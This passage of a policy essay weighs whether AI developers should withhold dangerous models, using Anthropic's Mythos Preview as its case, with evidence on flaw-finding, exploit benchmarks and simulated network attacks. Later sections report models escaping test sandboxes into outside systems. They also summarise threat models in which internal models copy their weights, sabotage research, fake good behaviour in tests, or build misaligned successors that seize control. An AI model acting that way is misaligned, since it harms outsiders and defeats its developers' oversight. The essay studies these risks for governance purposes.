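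Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be notified. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which this reasoning does not explain. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. The article still calls it reasonable to offer a guarded public model alongside a restricted one while security teams prepare.

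Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction, saying it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". A company could sincerely believe this, but the argument works only if Anthropic is safer than the developers it slows down, which Anthropic judged for itself. The company also thought that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its own researchers and saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, so the safety benefit of denying this help to others was probably small. The commercial benefit was probably small too, since the restriction affected a tiny share of traffic, although that share may understate the benefit because the affected users were the most likely to be building rival models. Anthropic's own system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading.

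The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to hinder competitors' work covertly and to justify it as a safety measure. It is weaker evidence about the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because outside evaluators had confirmed much of the danger Anthropic described.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, criticised the evidence that Anthropic published about Mythos Preview. The company gave no false-positive rate (how often the model reported flaws that were not there), so readers cannot tell how much expert work it takes to sort real flaws from false reports. It also did not compare the model with existing automated security tools, which would help show how much the model adds to what attackers could already do. Khlaaf argued that refusing even a limited release for independent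 evaluation suited Anthropic's safety-first image while making its claims harder to validate.

The security expert Bruce Schneier also noticed the missing false-positive rate, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*. Anthropic had reported that its security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time in a sample of 198. That figure is weak evidence about the model's unfiltered output. Schneier cited research on similar models, which found that an AI that detects nearly every real flaw may also report plausible flaws in code that has none.

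Khlaaf and Schneier are right that the missing figures made the danger harder to judge. But Anthropic could have published them without releasing the model, so leaving them out was a separate decision. A developer can also withhold a model from the public while letting evaluators test it. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed Mythos Preview and later tested Mythos 5, as did METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help. False positives matter less to an attacker, who can run an exploit to see whether it works, than to a maintainer, who has to read every report.

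### Large partners and open-weight rivals

A limited release requires someone to choose who gets access. Schneier thinks it made sense to start with the biggest software vendors, whose products are so widely used. But a group of about 50 organisations cannot supply the specialised knowledge needed to examine medical devices, industrial control systems or regional banks' software. He considers Anthropic's decision to withhold the model evidence that the company is serious, but he objects to a private company deciding alone which infrastructure people can defend first.

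Stenberg's experience shows how a smaller project can miss out. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, and he signed a contract for it. Weeks passed without access, and eventually somebody else offered to run a scan for him. The delay was probably administrative rather than a sign of favouritism, but it was surprising given that, by Stenberg's count, people have installed curl more than twenty billion times.

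The Stimson Center essay argues more broadly that restricted releases, together with export controls, concentrate control over AI in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from making computer systems more resilient. It also warns that other countries may turn to Chinese models if the United States can cut off their access to American ones. The essay concedes that "temporary restriction may have been the right choice" for Mythos, and its main concern is the precedent for less well-meaning companies. These effects are drawbacks of withholding even when the developer is sincere.

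Withholding may also help a developer argue for rules that burden its competitors. If a company considers its own model too dangerous to offer on servers it controls, it can argue that an equally capable open-weight model is even more dangerous. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, feared regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules that keep others out of the market. OpenAI replied that it saw open models as part of widening access to AI within a national framework, but it had not explained how that framework would work.

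Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot recall or update open-weight models, which is true whether or not it suits Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about how strictly governments should regulate them. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI later endorsed a weaker version without these requirements. Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter rules itself, which makes it harder to dismiss its position as an attack on rivals. Still, a company with billions in revenue can pay for compliance much more easily than a small developer.

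### Critics' interests and developers' motives

Some of the people who accuse developers of self-interest have something to gain too. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. He has also used alarming language himself, calling superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Lambert builds open models. AISLE, the security company that reported reproducing many of Anthropic's published examples with cheaper models, makes a rival tool for finding flaws. Ball later became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, although that does not show that he had a stake when he criticised Anthropic in June.

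These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims, but they do not make the claims false. For example, the figures Khlaaf asked for were missing.

Thompson, one of Anthropic's sharper critics, accepts that its cautious roll-out was justified and thinks the company sincerely believes its safety arguments. But he worries that these beliefs so regularly favour its business. He compares it most closely to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. Anthropic's legal form allows for such mixed motives because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). This duty lets the company sacrifice profit but doesn't specify when it should.

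Whether a developer should withhold a model depends on the effects of withholding it, which can be good even if the developer's motive is selfish. Motive matters mainly because the developer supplies most of the estimates of those effects. A developer that profits from withholding a model might overstate the danger or keep the model back after the danger has passed, while one that profits from releasing it might understate the danger or release the model too early.

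### How to tell safety from self-interest

Outsiders cannot observe a developer's motives, so they have to look for commitments that a safety-minded developer would accept and a purely commercial one would find inconvenient. One such commitment is to publish the criteria for withholding a model before having a model that meets them. OpenAI did something like this when it linked its limits on Astra to a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview at its own discretion. Published rules also need precise terms. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an online forum, argues that Anthropic broke its own disclosure policy. Part of the dispute is over whether giving the model to launch partners counted as a "public release", a term Anthropic had not defined.

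Outside testing would help too, especially if the developer could not choose the testers or veto their findings. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5 itself. Schneier proposes independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. All of these could work without a public release, and they would show whether a developer was highlighting its model's most frightening successes and leaving out its failures.

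A stated end date would make it harder to turn a temporary precaution into a lasting commercial advantage. Anthropic instead said it hoped to release models of this class once it had strong enough safeguards. Such a condition is sensible when nobody knows how long the work will take, but Anthropic alone decided when it had met this one. A fixed review date might be a good compromise. The developer could still extend the delay, but it would have to publish its reasons.

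The remaining sign is whether a developer shows the same restraint in its own use of a model. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Howard suggested a strict version, in which the company with the top model should not use it for frontier AI research but everyone else should have access. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, which seems doubtful because a competitor could use the model to overtake its maker. But the proposal does highlight the inconsistency of restricting other people's AI research on safety grounds while continuing one's own.

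How much a developer's internal use of a withheld model reveals about its motives depends on the hazard. A company that fears criminals will misuse a hacking tool can consistently let its own vetted staff use it. But if the company fears that AI research is moving too fast, its own research is part of the problem. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and no plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes using AI to improve AI the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and warns there that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed at this. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic's limits on who may use its models for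 hacking are therefore better evidence that it is concerned about misuse than that it is willing to give up its lead.

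## The objection that the danger is overstated

A developer can sincerely believe its model is dangerous and still be wrong. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 mostly did not come true, and in 2026 sceptics suspected that Anthropic was repeating the mistake with Claude Mythos Preview. The better-informed sceptics accepted that the model could find and exploit software flaws, but argued that withholding it did little to protect people because cheaper models that anybody could already use could do much the same.

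### Measuring marginal risk

The objection is about marginal risk. This is the right measure because a model can have alarming abilities without making the world more dangerous. A chatbot that accurately describes a deadly virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. One of their worked examples was the use of AI to find software flaws automatically:

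1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or governments could use a model to search software for flaws.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Attackers already had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Attackers also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose a whole system.
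4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open-weight model to automate the search.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Language models had already improved a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improvements in AI would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

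Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in early 2024, but the same method led them to judge it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open-weight image generators had already caused clear harm. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete, including the work of Seger and colleagues on cybersecurity. An incomplete study may be right about the danger, but it does not show that releasing a model would add to it.

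Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor said in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that they thought AI was helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and that panic about open release was unwarranted. They preferred regulating misuse, for instance by cracking down on websites that distribute abusive images.

The same steps work for a hosted model like Mythos Preview if we compare it with the other models available in the spring of 2026. By then some of the 2024 answers were out of date. A hacker had reportedly used an earlier Claude model to steal Mexican government records, so there was now evidence of real misuse, although it involved a model that was already public. Anthropic also disputed the last assumption, because it believed Mythos Preview could give attackers the advantage until defenders caught up.

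Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen risks. The baseline also shifts with each release. If every developer compares its new model only with the best one already available, each release may add little risk even though ten together add a great deal. A sceptic could reply that one company cannot stop this by withholding one model, which is true unless its competitors withhold theirs too.

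### Finding flaws

The sceptics' best-known experiment came from AISLE, the security company with a rival tool, within two days of Anthropic's announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight cheap models a short piece of code from the FreeBSD operating system, containing a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic had used as one of its main examples. He explained what the code was for and asked each model to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the much harder 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, although Fort's prompt hinted at what to consider.

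Fort then had to qualify the FreeBSD result. A reader had noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. When Fort tested seven models on both versions, every model flagged the broken code every time, but three also flagged the repaired code in all three attempts, and only one made no mistakes. A model that calls all code dangerous will never miss a flaw, so eight out of eight is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. It is still some evidence, because the models had described the actual flaw in the broken code.

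Researchers at Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, thought Fort had skipped the hardest part of the job, knowing where to look. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), they gave five models the whole files containing the same two flaws, with no hints and eight attempts at each flaw. No model gave a fully correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, with a partly correct explanation in two attempts. Once the researchers narrowed the FreeBSD file to the relevant function, a self-contained section of a program, all three leading commercial models recognised the problem every time. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult even then, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in every attempt.

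Semgrep's experiment is good evidence against the claim that anyone could have used a cheap model to find what Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD. It is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, because Semgrep did not run the same test on Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's results on OpenBSD came from about 1,000 runs rather than eight. A cheaper model might also find the flaw in a thousand attempts, but someone would then have to pick the correct report out of many wrong ones.

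Fort replies that good software around a model can do both the narrowing and the sorting. He compares the search to looking for lost keys in an enormous building, where a hundred competent people can do as well as one genius. AISLE's commercial system works this way with widely available models, and Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compares its public record with Anthropic's. In their April 2026 release, the makers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Fort counts three FreeBSD flaws for each company.

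These credits show that public models can find serious flaws in well-tested software. They are weak evidence of which model is better, because outsiders do not know how long Anthropic spent on either project. AISLE's security experts also spent about a year building its system. A government agency could probably build something similar, but most criminals could not, so a model that needs less expert help would still add some risk.

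XBOW, which sells automated security tests of live websites, compared the models more directly after Anthropic invited it to try Mythos Preview early. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports results on a benchmark built from open-source web applications with known flaws, in which a model passed only if it proved it could exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the website's source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5, a publicly available OpenAI model, was smaller. Mythos Preview was expensive, and XBOW often got better results for the same money by letting a cheaper model work longer.

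XBOW's staff found that the model was better than many earlier models at dismissing false reports but tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings. When they asked whether particular commands were safe to run on a customer's website, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Ziegler still calls the model a major advance, especially at reading code.

#### curl and Firefox

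The results from real projects seem to conflict. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Daniel Stenberg describes a run of Mythos Preview on curl's 178,000 lines of code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real flaw of low severity. The report also listed about twenty non-security bugs, nearly all of them genuine.

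Curl was an unusually hard target, which may help explain why only one flaw was found. Its developers had already used AI tools from AISLE, OpenAI and Zeropath, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg points out that the first tools to examine any code find the easy flaws.

Later discoveries in curl are harder for Anthropic's defenders to explain. SecurityWeek reported that curl's developers fixed 18 security flaws in a single June release, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. AISLE (2026) had found six of them. One of the 18 had been in curl since March 2001, so it must have been in the code that Mythos Preview scanned. By October another 22 flaws were awaiting publication, including one that Stenberg, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called "rather significant". Mythos Preview scanned the code only once, and a longer effort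 might have found more. But the scan clearly missed flaws that other people and tools could find. Stenberg also dates the surge in good AI-assisted reports to around March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the opposite experience. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the model found 271 of these for a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The model also found roughly a third of another 111 bugs that Mozilla discovered internally, for a total of about 300.

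Mozilla did not run a controlled comparison either. It credits the improvement to more capable models and much better techniques for using them. Before Mozilla had Mythos Preview, its engineers built a system that told a model where to look and required a reproducible test for each bug. That system had already found many serious bugs with Opus 4.6. More than 100 people then contributed code, so the April total partly reflects the work Mozilla put in.

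The two results are also easier to reconcile because a browser is far larger and more complicated than a file-transfer program like curl, and curl's developers had already removed many of the flaws that AI finds easily. Mythos Preview was probably better at finding flaws than any public model of the time, but a skilled team could get many of the same results without it.

### Exploiting flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in software may still be unable to attack with it. Mozilla rates a bug as high-severity when it causes certain kinds of crash, and generally does not check whether anybody could build a working exploit. A single bug is also rarely enough to get past Firefox's layers of protection, so the 180 high-severity bugs gave attackers fewer than 180 ways to take over a computer. Mozilla's logs show AI models repeatedly trying one type of attack and failing, because engineers had redesigned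 that part of the browser in response to earlier bug reports.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested how far AI models could get in exploiting 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. They gave each model a description of the flaw and the official fix, then let it work for up to 300 steps, with three attempts per flaw. Software, not human or AI judges, checked how far the model got, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choosing. The table shows the number of flaws for which each of four models reached each stage.

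| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gained some control inside V8's protective sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Gained some access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per attempt | $204 | $51 | $30 | $28 |

The public models did fairly well in the early stages, but almost all stopped at the sandbox, a barrier that confines whatever an attacker does inside V8. With occasional prompts to keep going, Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 16 flaws instead of 18. GPT-5.5 reached it once, when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's coding tool. In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded with an approach that Lee and another expert had privately dismissed as too complicated to work reliably.

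A difference of 18 to 1 is too large to be explained by chance or a slightly better setup. Extra time would probably not have closed the gap, since the weaker models did not generally fail because they ran out of steps. Mythos Preview made three attempts per flaw at about $204 per attempt, so its 18 successes cost roughly $1,400 each, including all its failures. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

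Lee and Brumley's test did not measure whether the models could find flaws, because the models already had the description and the fix. All 41 flaws were public, so exploits for them mainly threaten people who are slow to update. Reaching the final stage does not give an attacker control over the whole computer, since the researchers tested V8 alone and Chrome surrounds it with further barriers. They also did not measure whether the exploits would work reliably outside the laboratory.

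Fort's results do not contradict this. He asked his cheap models to reason about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, and they often gave sensible answers, but nobody ran their suggestions. None came up with the step that had made Mythos Preview's exploit work. Fort thinks this kind of invention may be what set Mythos Preview apart, and he says AISLE does not match it at writing exploits.

The gap did not last. OpenAI's later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5, according to OpenAI figures reported by the security company Penligent. These are overall scores, so we cannot compare them directly with the count of 18, but by this measure a broadly available model was almost level with the one Anthropic had withheld. Once GPT-5.6 Sol was available, the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview depended largely on how well OpenAI's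 safeguards stopped people from using GPT-5.6 Sol to develop exploits.

### General hacking

Breaking into an organisation takes many steps across many machines, and a model that writes excellent exploits might still be poor at planning the whole operation. To test this, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

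GPT-5.5, which the public could use, then also succeeded in three of ten attempts. This looked like strong evidence for the sceptics, but AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved before Anthropic had finished developing it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before.

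Mythos Preview's six out of ten against GPT-5.5's three out of ten suggests that Mythos Preview is better, but it isn't conclusive. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of Mythos Preview would still turn up nearly one time in five. AISI's shorter tasks cannot settle the matter because they had become so easy that two models could both get full marks and still differ a lot in ability. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

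It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to real attacks. AISI's simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, the models started with access to the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many organisations are weakly defended, so the danger is real. In general hacking, though, Mythos Preview added only modestly to what an attacker could already do with GPT-5.5.

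### Biology

Experiments have given less support to claims about biological weapons. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study by the research organisation RAND, in which people with access to AI models did no better in a simulated bioweapons exercise than people with only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle. Someone who has read how to do a laboratory procedure may still be unable to do it.

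In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to how likely the novices were to complete a core set of biology tasks.

The trial is better evidence than a written quiz because participants had to do the laboratory work themselves. It counts against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. But a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the help was useless, and a trial with 153 people can easily miss a modest benefit. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could already do the basic tasks and might want help with something harder.

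Later models may be different. No model could complete The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, so a test of mid-2025 models would have found that AI could not carry out that attack, and that finding would have been out of date within a year. Laboratory skill may improve more slowly than hacking, since a model cannot practise it by running code. Still, trials like this take so long to organise that their results will usually apply to models that developers have already replaced. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview found that it was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, which suggests that the problem had not disappeared by April 2026. However, this is one company's assessment of one model and cannot replace another trial.

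### Which claims hold up

Anthropic's best-supported claim was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working exploits. In the spring of 2026, no public model came close to it on the one benchmark that measured this skill in detail. The claim that the model was exceptional at finding flaws needs more qualification, because experts with good tools were already finding many serious ones. For general hacking, the evidence supports a real but smaller advantage over GPT-5.5, and only against weak defences. Nobody has shown that the models available to the public in mid-2025 gave beginners much help with practical biology.

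Sceptics who cite AISLE's work are therefore mostly answering a different claim from the one that best supports withholding. Fort argues that defenders rarely need to build exploits, because they can make a system safer by finding and fixing flaws. If he is right, the case for restricting a model like Mythos Preview is stronger, because defenders could use cheaper models for most of their work while attackers would lose the ability they needed most. But he may be understating what defenders would lose. Lee and Brumley point out that knowing which flaws an attacker could exploit helps a security team decide what to fix first, and Mozilla's 180 high-severity bugs show how long the list of flaws to fix can get.

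The sceptics' argument also gets stronger with time. In April 2026, withholding Mythos Preview kept a rare and dangerous skill from the public. After OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol broadly available, withholding Mythos Preview protected people much less.

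## The objection that a withheld model is still dangerous

Even if a model is very dangerous, withholding it from the public may not contain the danger, because the company usually keeps using it. The model can help build a more capable successor, escape the systems meant to confine it, attract thieves, or give a few people abilities that nobody else has. Outsiders may hear nothing about any of this. Anthropic accepts at least part of this objection. It told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

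A company would normally use a model internally whether or not it released the model, so the danger from internal use is not a reason for release. The objection counts against withholding only if withholding makes that danger worse, for instance by hiding it or by leaving the company freer to build the next model. This added danger is the *G* in the formula for the value of a delay.

### Dangers that begin before release

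In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised developers' safety policies for concentrating on tests before public release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mostly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it while it is still inside the company. Somebody could steal the model's weights, or employees could misuse it. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, could also pursue goals its developers never intended. METR suggested that such an agent might sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

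METR also pointed out that training a model is harder to undo than using one. A company can end the risks of using a model by stopping its use, but somebody could still steal the stored weights. We already expect laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to take strong precautions long before anybody applies their work, and METR thought the same should be true for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

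*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, observes that companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. An internal model may also have access that no customer's copy has. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites the Apollo paper on the danger that a model could exploit its access to weights and to the systems that train new models. A misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from its developer's, could distort safety research, plant flaws in code, or corrupt its successors' training data.

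Some companies may also guard their internal models less carefully than their public ones. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies had often not applied safeguards to the models they used themselves. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a filter that blocks questions about hacking hinders staff testing a model's hacking skills. Leaving out safeguards that monitor for the model's own misbehaviour is harder to excuse, because those matter most where the model has the most access.

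Anthropic's experience suggests that the risk of theft is real too. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026), the company decided around early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers. It moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic would still have needed to do this work if it had sold Mythos Preview as a hosted service, because it would have had the same weights to protect.

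### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models got into the Hugging Face platform after large numbers of agents coordinated with one another. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude had escaped its sandboxes, the closed-off environments used for testing, and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in both cases the agents started from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

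The break-ins show that a model can harm outsiders without a public release. They are weaker evidence of how models behave during ordinary work inside a company, because a test of hacking skill encourages a model to hack. They also don't show that withholding made anything worse, since a developer planning a public release would want to run the same tests first, with the same risk.

Gizmodo suggests that Anthropic's incidents might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. If so, other companies benefit when a developer reports an accident promptly, whether or not it releases the model.

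Both companies responded by suspending some of their internal work. Anthropic paused outside tests of the hacking abilities of its pre-release models, and briefly paused its own tests until it had put new measures in place. OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing development of its unreleased Astra model to introduce stricter security controls and better sandboxes. It later reported a broader pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet altogether. Unlike withholding a model from customers, pauses like these directly reduce the internal danger, at least while they last.

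### Models that build their successors

A more worrying version of the objection is that an internal model could help build one that takes control. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, describes this as a cycle. A company uses an AI internally for research, and that AI helps build a more capable one. If the new AI has both the desire and the ability to take control, it does so once it is widely deployed. Otherwise the company uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

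In this account, the AI that takes control gets its goals from the internal AI that built it, so a safety check just before public release may come too late. The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December 2027, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have intervened.

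A company might hope to avoid the danger by withholding a hazardous AI until it was safe. According to the post, this probably wouldn't work. The AI might behave well in tests in order to get released, or outwit the people trying to restrain it. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful system. Even if none of this led to its release, the AI might escape, or somebody might steal its weights and deploy it elsewhere. The same reasoning applies if a small group wants to seize power and the AI faithfully helps them.

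The argument assumes that an internal AI can do most AI research with little human help. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that no AI could yet build its own successor without human involvement, but that one might soon be able to.

The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

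These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be easier to speed up than progress on messier tasks. The figures also combine the help Anthropic got from its withheld models with the help it got from publicly available ones. Still, they suggest that internal models were already helping to build their successors, with people steering the work.

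A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it says these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The cycle described in the AI Futures post has therefore probably begun in a weak form, but its most dangerous steps are still a forecast.

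### How withholding could make the danger worse

The AI Futures post recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It criticizes Anthropic for using Mythos internally from 24 February and still not releasing it four months later. This is accurate for the unguarded model but incomplete, because Anthropic had already launched the guarded Fable 5. Export controls had taken Fable 5 offline by the time the post appeared. The public waited 15 weeks for a model of roughly Mythos's class, had it for three days, then lost it for almost three weeks.

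In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's report to estimate the capability gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September. The gap averaged about five points on the report's capability index, counting each internal model from the date when most employees could use it. The estimate is useful for tracking whether the gap is growing, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the gap is, since a small rise in general ability might bring a large rise in one hazardous skill, or none.

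The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he points out that the same delay matters more when progress is faster. If METR's central estimate is right, a 15-week delay at Anthropic now covers about as much progress on well-defined tasks as a 30-week delay used to.

Patel also thinks the delays will get longer. Before a company releases a model, it has to build classifiers, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for customer needs, such as designing presentations, that don't help AI research. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs. A company that expects to profit far more from reaching superintelligence first may decide that releasing models is not worth the effort.

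*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage of the essay that gives some evidence for this. The passage cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, which reported that Anthropic's own staff and systems accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The firm also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and internal use of Claude. These are one investor's numbers, and heavy internal use does not prove that a company will stop serving customers while it still needs revenue or investors. The incentives Patel describes would become much stronger if a company no longer needed either.

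#### Power in a few hands

Withholding a model can also concentrate power in the company that built it. METR thought that most people would not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. A company with a much better model than anyone else's could use it to find flaws in rivals' software, plan a political campaign or win in financial markets. It would not need to break any safeguards, because it controls them. A single employee with enough access might do some of this without the company's knowledge.

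Public release would help by giving other people similar tools and making it harder to surprise them. METR used the example of image generators. Once people know that a model can produce convincing photographs of any scene, they can learn to distrust photographs instead of being fooled by them. A government that did not know an AI company could break into its systems could similarly be caught off guard.

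But hosted release would spread power less than its advocates sometimes imply. The company would still run the servers, see what customers were doing, and decide which requests to block. It could also keep the less guarded version for itself and a few vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. No AI company is publicly known to have used a withheld model to seize power, so this part of the argument rests on what such a model would make possible. That possibility is a fairly good reason to limit the gap before it gets large, because responding afterwards would be hard.

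### Patel's rule: public use first

Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. He hopes the rule would alert the public and governments to what is coming, reduce racing and the concentration of power, and help developers learn from experience how to align their models. Brinton had suggested a similar rule a week earlier, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research.

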